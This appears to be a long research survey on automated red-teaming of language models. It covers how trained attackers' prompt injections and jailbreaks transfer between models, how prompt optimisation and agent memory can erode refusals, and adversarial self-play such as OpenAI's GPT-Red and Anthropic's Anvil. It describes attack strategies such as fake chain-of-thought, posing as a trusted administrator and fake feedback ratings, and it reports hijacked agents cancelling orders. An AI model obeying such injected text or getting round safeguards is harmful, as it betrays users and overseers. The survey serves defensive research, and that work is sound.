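| gpt-oss-20b | 98% | 47% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69% | 72% | 59% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 45% | 0% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
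| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

More reasoning stopped every attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and halved the first attacker's success rate on gpt-oss-20b. But it made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite more vulnerable, so a provider can't assume that extra reasoning protects a model. On gpt-oss-20b, medium reasoning effort helped much less against an attacker that had trained against that model at medium effort. That attacker succeeded 95% of the time, but it had also used a different easy target, which may explain part of the difference.

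Practice on the hardened model often produced attacks that transferred better than those from practice on the ordinary one. On GPT-4o, which has no effort setting, the success rates were 43% and 11% respectively. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the attackers also had different easy targets. Easy targets may teach an attacker tricks that don't work on other models. But an attacker can also learn little from a target that is too hard. When Shilov and colleagues trained at medium effort against gpt-oss-20b with their own defence, only 3.2% of the attacks on it succeeded during training.

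The zeros also need careful interpretation, because Shilov and colleagues sent each model one fixed set of 100 injections per attacker and counted a model as resisting if it asked a question instead of calling a tool. In their own tests, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting. Asking helps protect a user who reads the question, but it doesn't show that the model recognised the attack. A zero also doesn't show how the model would fare against an attacker trained directly on it.

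Transfer results go out of date quickly because providers keep replacing their models. When Nellessen and Kachman published in February 2026, the Claude 3 Haiku they tested was nearly two years old. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, the attacker trained on the hardened model succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and never on GPT-5 mini at medium effort. An attack that works on an old model may therefore fail on its successor, but successors aren't always more resistant, as persuasion attacks on Fable 5.1 showed.

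### Jailbreaks for harmful knowledge

Success at prompt injection or tool misuse doesn't show that an attacker can extract forbidden knowledge. A jailbreak has to overcome a refusal, but a model may not refuse an injected request to unlock a door. Skill at jailbreaking may not carry over to injection either, because, as Chen, Zhang and Tramèr point out, making a model generally willing to comply doesn't make it produce a tool call with the right details. On the small open model Qwen3 4B, injections succeeded 23.0% of the time with GCG and 42.5% with AutoInject.

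Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Atoxia*, tested the transfer of a policy trained for jailbreaks. The attacker receives a harmful answer y* and writes text a, consisting of a question and the opening of a reply, that should lead the target to produce something similar. Its reward is

r = log p<sub>θ</sub>(y* | a),

the logarithm of the probability that the target assigns to that answer. The reward gives partial credit without a judge, but calculating it requires probabilities that closed services generally don't supply for text of the customer's choosing. Du and colleagues therefore trained on open Llama models and relied on transfer to reach closed ones.

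The attacker trained on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 25.0% of AdvBench test requests against GPT-4o with one attempt and 61.5% with ten, when GPT-4o itself judged the answers. On GPT-4o mini, the figures were 13.5% and 44.2%. A keyword check gave higher rates, including 41.4% for one attempt on GPT-4o. By the same check, the attacker reached only 18.3% on Llama 2 7B, the model it was trained to attack. A high rate on a new model can therefore reflect how easy that model is to attack rather than how well the attack transferred. Du and colleagues report no results for an untrained attacker on the closed models, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

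Jailbreak-R1 was also trained against open models, and other researchers have since measured how well its attacks transfer. Using AdvBench requests, Wen and colleagues measured success rates on GPT-4o of 9.6% with one attempt and 47.1% with ten. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 1.0% and 2.9%. These rates are lower than those Guo and colleagues reported on HarmBench, but the benchmarks differ, and the judging and number of attempts may differ too. The Claude results give little reason to expect the attacks to transfer reliably to Claude.

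RL-Hammer reached 99.0% on GPT-4o and 97.1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same jailbreak comparison. Wen and colleagues don't report separate training and test targets for these figures, so they are not evidence of transfer. HarmBench's classifier judged the answers, and it sometimes counts harmless ones as successful attacks. All the closed models in these jailbreak tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of whether a policy trained on an open model could extract forbidden knowledge from a leading closed model today.

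### Why some attacks transfer

Nellessen and Kachman propose that models share weaknesses when their developers used similar safety methods and data, which could explain why an attack on one works on another. RL-Hammer provides some support, because the attacker trained against Meta-SecAlign 8B succeeded 99% of the time on Meta-SecAlign 70B, a larger model hardened in a similar way. But Slingshot, which was trained against another Qwen2.5 model, did worse on the 14B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5 than on DeepSeek or Gemini. Providers don't publish enough about their safety data for outsiders to test the idea directly on closed models.

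Models may also represent and refuse requests in similar ways. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models using 10,000 ordinary prompts. For each prompt, it identified the 100 others with the most similar internal representations in each model, then measured how much these lists overlapped between models. Jailbreaks never transferred weakly between models with very similar representations, but they sometimes transferred well between dissimilar models too. Close similarity may therefore be sufficient for transfer, but it isn't necessary. The study shows a correlation, and shared training data could produce both the similarity and the transfer.

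Models have different refusal habits, so Slingshot's wording got past refusals on some models but triggered more of them on others. Compared with an untrained attacker following attack advice, Slingshot lowered the refusal rate from 66.8% to 10.0% on Qwen2.5 32B and from 47.6% to 14.7% on DeepSeek. It raised the rate from 69.9% to 99.5% on Claude 3 Haiku and from 61.6% to 99.0% on GPT-5 Nano.

The third proposed reason is that some wording works on many models. Slingshot learned short, forceful commands that resembled instructions from a system, rather than the elaborate persuasion Nellessen and Kachman expected. Allowing several turns of conversation raised peak success only from 73.1% to 77.4%. RL-Hammer's attackers often learned to put one fixed frame around the attacker's request, polite in some training runs and commanding in others. An attacker could reuse such a frame without running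 the policy.

In June 2026 Willison described experiments in which researchers rewrote injected text, without changing its meaning, so that it looked less like the format a model associates with a particular speaker. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Models that identify speakers partly by style would all be vulnerable to text that imitates a trusted speaker. The experiments support the idea that style matters, but they don't show that one style works on every model. The refusals by Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5 Nano suggest that it doesn't.

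Some attacks that transfer between models don't use ordinary persuasion. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found that strings built around one odd, repeated word fragment worked on up to 70 combinations of task and goal on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fragment came from the examples in the attacker's instructions. A provider that looks only for persuasive or commanding language could miss attacks like these.

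## How prompt tuning can weaken refusals without a planned attack

The attackers described so far were all rewarded for causing harm. A company that trains a prompt policy to get tax returns right has no such aim, but the training might still make the target model refuse less often. Most task scores give no credit for a refusal, so the policy gains from any wording that prevents refusals, including justified ones. This is a hypothesis, and there appears to be no published test of whether a policy trained only on harmless tasks changes how often a closed model refuses harmful requests. The available evidence comes from experiments that resemble this case to varying degrees.

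### What a task score rewards

Suppose a company trains a policy on 200 tasks from its customers, and the target refuses 10 of them. Each refusal scores 0. If the policy finds wording that prevents all ten refusals, and the target then completes all ten tasks correctly, the mean score rises by

10 / 200 = 5 percentage points.

If the target gets only 70% of those tasks right, the gain is 3.5 points. Suppose six of the refusals were mistakes and four were justified because the customer wanted help with hiding income. A grader that checks only whether the target did what the customer asked gives the same credit for all ten. Tuning can therefore remove the justified refusals along with the mistaken ones, and the company sees only that its score went up.

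Group-relative training can strongly favour advice that prevents refusals. If two of eight pieces of advice prevent a refusal, the update favours whatever distinguishes them from the other six. But the policy learns nothing from a group in which every attempt is refused, so the pressure to avoid refusals comes from requests that the target refuses only some of the time. The target's firmest refusals would weaken only if wording learned on other tasks also worked on those requests.

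Whether prompt tuning would weaken refusals depends on what the policy learns. It might learn something narrow, such as explaining that a question about gambling income is routine. It might also learn to tell the target model to complete every task in full and leave out objections, which could affect unrelated requests. If an optimiser produced a single system prompt containing that instruction, it would apply to every input, but a prompt policy writes new advice each time and might write something different for a harmful request.

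Developers can also weaken a model's refusals unintentionally when they train its weights. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training open models to answer harmless requests they had tended to refuse could also make them comply with harmful ones, though only under certain conditions.

### Ordinary optimisers with a harmful goal

The largest effects come from experiments that deliberately rewarded harm. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) used three optimisers built for ordinary tasks (GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA) to rewrite a system prompt using 150 harmful questions. GPT-5.1 scored the danger of each answer from 0 to 1, and the optimisers searched for prompts that raised this score. The table shows the mean score for each target.

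| Target | Starting prompt | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.103 | 0.236 | 0.347 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.090 | 0.746 | 0.477 | 0.792 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.215 | 0.581 | 0.469 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.645 | 0.704 | 0.734 | 0.774 |

SIMBA raised the score more than sevenfold on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model, and almost ninefold on the small open model Qwen3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose least, but it already gave dangerous answers before optimisation. The starting prompt told every model to always answer the question, so the first column may overstate how dangerous the models are in normal use. The same judge supplied both the reward and the final score, so some of the increase may come from prompts that exploited its mistakes. The researchers read 25 of the answers and agreed with the judge's scores.

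These results show that tools many companies already use can find wording that weakens a closed model's refusals, but not that the tools would find it while searching for something else.

### Feedback that leaves out safety

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, varied the feedback but kept the optimiser's stated goal the same. They used TextGrad, an optimiser in which a language model criticises the target's answers and revises the prompt. GPT-4.1 was both the optimiser's model and the target, and the starting system prompt only called it a helpful assistant. The optimiser ran for 50 rounds of ten harmful requests from HarmBench, and they measured attack success on 300 other requests. The next table gives the success rate before optimisation and the highest rate reached in any round.

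| Feedback given to the optimiser | Before | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 7% | 5% |
| Correctness score | 8% | 27% |
| Helpfulness score, with fake ratings added to the requests | 7% | 30% |
| Harmfulness score in place of helpfulness | 7% | 54% |

The last two rows are attacks. The attacker can produce the 30% without access to the scoring system, by adding text that looks like a rating to each request, with a high number on requests likely to draw a harmful answer. The optimiser treated these ratings as real feedback and wrote a system prompt that included the heading "Minimizing Refusals". Clearly marking where each request began and ended reduced the highest rate to 15%. When only a tenth of the training requests came from HarmBench and the rest were mostly harmless, the attack still raised the rate from 8% to 18%.

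The correctness score matters more for the hypothesis because nobody had tampered with it. Optimising for it weakened the target's refusals, while optimising for the helpfulness score from the same reward model did not. With the helpfulness score, the optimiser responded to the first batch of harmful requests by telling the target to put safety first. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues suggest that this score already favoured harmless answers to some extent. A company could easily choose either score without thinking about refusals.

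However, every training request in that experiment was harmful, unlike most of a company's tasks. The 27% is also the highest of 50 measurements, so it somewhat exaggerates the effect. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise of 19 points on 300 requests, but a company that stopped at a different round might get a much safer prompt.

A reviewer would easily spot the phrase "Minimizing Refusals". Optimised prompts often describe what they exploit in ordinary language. In one set of experiments, researchers rewarded GEPA for prompts that made a model agree with users' delusions, but only when the user had a record of trusting AI uncritically. The resulting prompt explained how to recognise such users and told the model to validate their beliefs. Removing those instructions stopped the behaviour. In other cases, harmless-looking phrases that remained after similar editing still caused some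 of the unwanted behaviour.

A prompt policy is harder to check this way. A reviewer can read each piece of advice, but the tendencies that produce it are in the policy's weights, so the reviewer has to read many pieces of advice and may still miss the kind of request that matters.

### Experience from harmless tasks

The closest evidence comes from agents that keep notes on earlier tasks. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which agents carried out harmless tasks on websites and in simulated households, and saved short notes on how they had done them. The agents later received harmful tasks, with the three most relevant notes added to the prompt. The models' weights did not change.

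Attack success rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks in a web browser, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are for agents with a fixed set of notes. The researchers also tested agents that kept adding notes as they worked, and compared them with agents whose system instructions were padded to the same length. The table gives attack success for the two closed models.

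| Benchmark and model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART, GPT-4o | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% |
| BrowserART, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% |
| Household tasks, GPT-4o | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Household tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |

The longer prompt therefore explains little of the increase. The researchers attribute the increase to the content of the notes, mostly instructions for getting things done. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

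These notes had not been selected using a reward for preventing refusals. If advice about completing tasks has the same effect, a prompt policy could weaken refusals even when the target never refuses anything during training. The problem would then be more common than the worked example suggests.

The researchers examined cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that some notes had only helped the agent format its output correctly. The agent could then complete a harmful task that it had previously tried and failed to do, without having become less willing to refuse. This accounted for 5% of the cases for GPT-4o on BrowserART and 39% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the household tasks.

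*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a bigger change in a coding agent built on an open-weight Qwen3 model. After the agent accumulated memories, its refusal rate fell by 45% and attack success rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Neither experiment trained a model to write advice, and notes on past tasks may affect a target differently from a trained policy's advice. But both experiments added text from earlier work to the prompt of an otherwise unchanged model, and a prompt policy also adds text to an unchanged model's prompt.

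### Evidence that the damage may be limited

Prompt optimisers don't necessarily damage behaviour that their score leaves out. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested this with GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, using hypotheses and measurements fixed in advance. In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions about several paragraphs of text. The initial prompt told it to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the text didn't contain enough information. The optimisers trained only on answerable questions and received only the accuracy score, so they gained nothing from preserving this instruction. In the worked example, the optimiser likewise gains nothing from preserving justified refusals.

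A limit on reply length made the optimisers appear to weaken the model's refusals. With replies limited to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), the share of unanswerable questions that the model correctly declined fell from 89% to between 22% and 58%, depending on the optimiser. The new prompts had made the model write out its reasoning first, and many replies reached the limit before the answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model declined 88% to 90% of the unanswerable questions, and its accuracy on the others rose from 19% to between 55% and 64%.

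Han and Kim's result is good evidence against the idea that optimisers generally weaken whatever they aren't scored on. It is less informative about safety training, because the model was following an explicit instruction that remained in nearly all the optimised prompts, while refusals of harmful requests mostly come from the weights. They tested no harmful requests. Each run tried at most ten prompts, far fewer than a prompt policy writes during training, and the study could have missed changes smaller than about 15 points.

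In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) offer a less direct comparison. They used an AI coding agent to search for better versions of the program around a model, including its prompts. Their safety score gave equal weight to refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones. A search for accuracy alone reached 0.569, and a search that also rewarded safety and low cost reached 0.781. They don't give a score from before the search, so the accuracy-only search may have reduced safety or may just not have improved it. TextGrad reached 0.747 in the same comparison without a separate safety goal.

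Asawa and colleagues checked their advisers for unwanted side effects by testing mathematical ability. GPT-4o mini was about as accurate on MATH-500 with advisers trained to suit users' tastes in reviews and maths explanations as it was without them. They argue that the method is robust because the target's weights stay the same. Fixed weights preserve what the target knows, but the experiments with notes and system prompts show that its refusals can still change. The same advisers could easily be tested on a set of harmful requests.

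### When fewer refusals are an improvement

A lower refusal rate may be what the company should want. Models often refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes this to the examples used in safety training. The harmful requests in those examples also contain harmless words and phrases, and the model learns to refuse in response to these as well as to the harmful content. If all ten refusals in the worked example had been over-refusals, a policy that prevented them would have improved the product without making it less safe.

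Developers can reduce over-refusal without making a model more compliant with harmful requests. Qi, Lyu and colleagues did this in *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) by changing how a model chooses its next word. Averaged over five datasets, refusals of harmless requests fell by 10.35%, while refusals of malicious ones rose by 0.13%. Their method compares the model's word probabilities with and without an extreme safety instruction, so most customers of a closed model couldn't use it.

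Different models also combine the two faults in very different ways. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and measured

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request).

Across models, there was practically no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of harmful ones. A 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 refused even fewer harmless requests (0.3%) but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of harmful ones. Airavata, a model for Indian users, did badly on both, refusing 40.7% of harmless requests and giving unsafe answers to 11.7% of harmful ones. An overall refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of safety, although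 a comparison between models can't show what happens when training changes one model's prompts.

### A before-and-after test

A company could distinguish erosion from improvement by measuring how often the model refuses clearly harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky, both before and after it trains the policy. XSTest, one of the benchmarks that Hasan and Biswas used, pairs safe and unsafe requests with similar structures, so differences in wording are less likely to explain the result.

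The target should answer every request under four conditions:

- with no advice
- with advice from the policy before training
- with advice from the trained policy
- with neutral text of the same length as the advice

Comparing the second and third conditions shows what training changed, since even an untrained policy's advice can affect the target. The last condition separates the effect of the advice from the effect of a longer prompt. The policy should see each test request and write its advice as it would in normal use, because it may respond differently to harmful requests.

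| Refusals of harmless requests | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | No change | Training removed mistaken refusals |
| Fewer | More | The target complies more readily in general |
| No change | More | Training weakened justified refusals |
| No change | No change | Any gain on the task came from elsewhere |

The tester should count empty or truncated replies separately. Otherwise, a policy that makes the target run out of tokens could look safer than it is. With agents, the tester also needs to separate refusals from failed attempts, because a more capable agent will complete more harmful tasks even if it is no more willing to try them.

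Judging the answers to harmful requests will probably be the hardest part. Hasan and Biswas used two judge models, whose verdicts largely matched on over-refusal but differed substantially on harmful compliance. The test should therefore use the same judges throughout, and people should read the answers whose verdicts changed. Answers also vary between runs, so the tester should run the original condition twice to see how many verdicts change by chance.

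Small tests can miss a serious weakening of refusals. If the rate of unsafe answers doubled from 5% to 10%, a tester comparing two separate samples would need about 430 harmful requests in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Using the same requests in every condition usually reduces the number needed.

The company also has to decide in advance how much harmful compliance it will accept. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) propose a suitable rule for a related problem, choosing prompts for a model that screens requests. They look for prompts that let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the share of missed attacks below a fixed limit α. They count a prompt as meeting the limit only if a statistical upper bound on its share of missed attacks is below α. The standard optimisers they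 discuss, including GEPA, maximise an average score and enforce no such limit.

The same rule could choose between versions of a prompt policy. The company would discard any version whose upper bound on harmful compliance exceeded α, then pick the one with the best task score. If a version produced no unsafe answers to 300 harmful requests, the 95% upper bound would be

1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 1.0%.

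Testing ten versions makes it more likely that at least one will get a good result by chance. A simple correction divides the allowed error of 5% by ten, which raises the bound to about 1.8%. That version would still pass a limit of 2%, but not one of 1.5%. The bound applies only to requests drawn from the same source as the test requests, so it doesn't cover someone who keeps rewriting a request until the target complies.

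## Training the target against learned attackers

An attacker who keeps rewriting a request will sooner or later use wording that no fixed test contained. Providers can prepare a model for this through adversarial training, in which they attack the model as it learns and reward it for resisting. Researchers first used the idea in image recognition, training classifiers on pictures altered to fool them. For language models, the attacks have mostly come from human testers, other models prompted to attack, and attempts seen in real use. OpenAI's paper *GPT-Red* argues that these collections are too small. A model can learn the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to other attacks. A model trained to attack can keep supplying new attacks and adapt as the target improves.

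### Two models that train each other

In self-play, an attacker and a defender learn at the same time by competing with each other. OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, this way, mainly on prompt injection. The defender is an agent with an ordinary task, such as answering a question from search results, and the attacker tries to hijack it. One round goes as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address.
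2. It picks a place where a real attacker might be able to write, such as the body of an email or part of a web page.
3. The attacker drafts text for that place, tries its drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach earns nothing.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task from that point.
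6. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns one if it ignores the attack and completes its own task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

OpenAI studied this process in a smaller experiment, where the attacker had to make a defender break its standing instructions. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Early in training, the attacker made simple attempts to override the instructions, and later it used more elaborate attacks. Later versions of the attacker were also better at beating nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker had not forgotten its old skills while learning new ones.

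The defender has to keep learning too. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a fixed defender, the attacker did well against that defender but worse against others, and was more likely to repeat one kind of attack. Even with a single learning defender, attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses, which rewarded it for probing each one. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the other eight.

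### Why the defender must also do its job

A defender rewarded only for resisting attacks can score well by doing nothing. For example, an agent that never opens emails won't obey instructions hidden in them. This strategy fails when the defender is also rewarded for completing its task.

A chatbot that receives harmful requests has no separate task to complete, so it also needs harmless requests to answer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use both kinds in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, where one model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a plain request. If the request is harmful, such as one for a program that deletes government files, the attacker disguises it. If the request only resembles a harmful one, such as one for a program that reads public government files, the attacker makes it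 look suspicious. As the defender, the model then answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

Another model judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender gains h points for a harmless answer and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains f points for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses f for doing the opposite. The attacker wins when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request. The table shows the defender's score for three simple strategies when h and f are both 1 and half the requests are harmful.

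| Defender's strategy | Harmful request | Harmless request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | +2 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer everything | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refuse only harmful requests | +2 | +2 | 2 |

If every request were harmful, the target could earn the maximum score of 2 by refusing everything. The attacker could change the mix of harmful and harmless requests by turning one kind into the other, so it earns a bonus for preserving the intent of the original.

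Training one model on opposite rewards could easily go wrong. Liu and colleagues found it essential to normalise the two roles separately, so that the training algorithm compares attacks only with other attacks and defences only with other defences.

They tested the method on five open-weight Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Among models that already had safety training, it reduced attack success by up to 95%, the best case across 14 benchmarks. The models also became substantially more robust than those trained on a fixed collection of attacks. An attacker trained against a fixed defender kept returning to a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, and the method's attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning.

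The trained models rarely refused harmless requests, but the quality of their ordinary conversation could suffer. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues also trained each model on its own ordinary answers. Their study directly concerns refusals of harmful requests, but only in models much smaller than the leading closed ones.

### What a perfect defender would guarantee

Liu and colleagues also proved that self-play would make a model safe if it reached a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its own. Their proof uses a simpler version of the game, in which a judge gives each answer a score r. The defender tries to raise the score, the attacker tries to lower it, and a plain refusal scores 0.

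Let v be the average score at equilibrium. The defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so v can't be below 0. The attacker could send only the prompt with the lowest score, so no prompt can score below v. For every prompt a, the defender's answer d(a) therefore satisfies

r(a, d(a)) ≥ v ≥ 0,

which means that the judge considers every answer safe.

This guarantee is limited because the judge may be wrong about what is safe. The proof also assumes the attacker can find any prompt, but a trained attacker explores only some. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice, and they trained with the more complicated rewards described above.

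The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful model either. Suppose the attacker sends only requests for which no answer scores higher than a refusal. A defender that refuses everything then loses nothing, and the attacker can't lower the defender's score, so the two are at equilibrium. The real game includes harmless requests to prevent this.

### GPT-Red and the model trained against it

*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI was already using reinforcement learning to automate attacks on its Atlas browser agent. GPT-Red is a far larger effort. It started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of recent GPT-5 models. Few outsiders could afford to train such an attacker, and OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use.

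To measure GPT-Red's strength, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of the scenarios and human testers on 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red*. The scenarios differed from those in its training. However, GPT-Red could test its drafts on the defender before submitting an attack, which explains part of its success. The paper also cautions that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

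OpenAI then tried GPT-Red on a working system, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals:

- cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50
- ordering a new item worth more than $100 and offering it for $0.50
- cancelling another customer's order

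The attack used false details to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. This result comes from only one system, but it shows that an attacker can practise on a close copy and then succeed on the original.

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. The clearest improvement was against "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered. These imitate the target's reasoning, so the target may treat the attacker's instruction as a conclusion it has already reached. They succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

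On GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-Red's direct prompt injections now succeed 0.05% of the time. These injections try to make the model break a higher-priority instruction, such as an order to keep a PIN secret. OpenAI averaged the rate over all attempts, so a persistent attacker could do better. If attempts were independent, 1,000 of them would have about a 39% chance of at least one success, though real attempts are rarely independent. For indirect injections in the rebuilt competition, GPT-Red's average success rate on GPT-5.6 was below 4%, without the additional protections that OpenAI places around the model in normal use.

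A model can also appear more resistant because it refuses more requests or has become less capable. OpenAI tested for both and reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected and that its gains in resistance did not come from refusing legitimate requests. The announcement gives no figures for these checks.

These results all concern prompt injection and do not measure how often GPT-5.6 refuses harmful requests. GPT-Red's training did include jailbreaks, with a reward based on how close the defender's answer came to a maximally harmful one. OpenAI rejected attacks that already contained the forbidden material and only asked the defender to translate or reword it, since the answer would give the attacker nothing new. GPT-Red was trained less on jailbreaks than on prompt injection, and *GPT-Red* reports no success rates for jailbreaks.

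FAR.AI, an outside research organisation, tested the safeguards of four models against attempts to get help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held, while testers bypassed those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. This doesn't show how much training against GPT-Red contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's result, because a model's safeguards include much besides that training.

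### Anvil, a general agent used as an attacker

Anthropic built an automated attacker called Anvil, which runs many Claude sessions in parallel. Each session sends requests to the target, reads the replies and changes its approach. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, but Anvil relies mainly on Claude's existing general ability to reason and carry out long tasks.

Anvil's results, unlike the main GPT-Red results, include a direct comparison with human testers on harmful requests. Anthropic had paid outside testers to find jailbreaks for eight questions about biological weapons, and it gave Anvil the same questions. Anvil and the testers both faced three generations of the classifiers that screen conversations with Anthropic's models, which made 24 pairs of question and classifier. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Anvil had beaten the best human submission on 23 pairs and tied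 on the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the testers took weeks or months. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same eight questions.

智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's later technical post, gives further results. In one test, the aim was to make a model reveal the reasoning that Anthropic normally hides from customers. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, whereas human experts needed about 102,200. The timing of a first success depends heavily on luck, so the ratio of 235 to 1 is a rough guide at best. Better evidence of Anvil's advantage is that it had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks by the time it had sent as many requests as the experts needed for their first leak. Anvil's worst leaks were about as serious as the experts' worst.

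In a cybersecurity test, Anvil got the target models to complete all 24 combinations of task and model, each within 3.5 hours. Outside experts tried 22 combinations and reported success on 11. Anthropic rejected nine of those because the experts had used a less protected model to write or run some of the attack code. This rule is reasonable for testing one model's safeguards, but a real attacker could use a second model, so 11 may be a more realistic count than two.

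Anvil also has tools for examining the classifiers' scores. An ordinary customer doesn't see these scores, so the results may overstate what an outsider could do with the same agent.

People still tried a wider range of attacks. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the human and automated attacks into 54 strategies. Of these, 30 were used by both people and Anvil, 18 were used only by people, and six only by Anvil. The six that only Anvil used were more effective, with a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for the 18 that only people used. But a provider that relied on Anvil alone would have missed a third of the strategies.

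### What specialised training adds

Anvil's success makes it unclear whether a provider needs to train an attacker. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 is a good test because GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, so any difference between them comes from the additional training.

In the rebuilt competition, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human testers when it had to write a single attack without trying it first. It did much better when it could test drafts on the defender. GPT-Red tended to run more tests than GPT-5.5, but it did better even when both ran the same number. Much of an attacker's strength therefore comes from being able to experiment, but training adds to it.

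OpenAI also compared GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 on ten new tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Each attacker had three runs with the same tools and could carry lessons from one task to the next. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern resembles the Red-TTT results, where learning during the attack succeeded on many requests for which repeated attempts had always failed.

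A trained attacker is also more useful for improving the defender. In OpenAI's smaller experiment, defenders improved fastest and ended up most resistant when they faced a learning attacker. They did less well against an attacker with fixed weights, even one that could refine its attacks by testing them.

Anvil's results show that better tools and a stronger underlying model can improve performance substantially without such training. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, compared with 75 for Anthropic's previous automated system, which lacked some of Anvil's tools. Anvil also generally succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model. There appears to be no published comparison of Anvil and GPT-Red on the same targets, so it is unclear whether a provider with a limited budget should spend it on tools or on training.

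An outsider would find it difficult to copy Anvil with a closed model. When Anthropic turned on the attacking Claude model's safeguards, the safeguards blocked up to 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. An outsider would probably have to use an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Training may matter more in that case, because an open model is likely to start with less skill.

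### Whether resistance extends to new attackers

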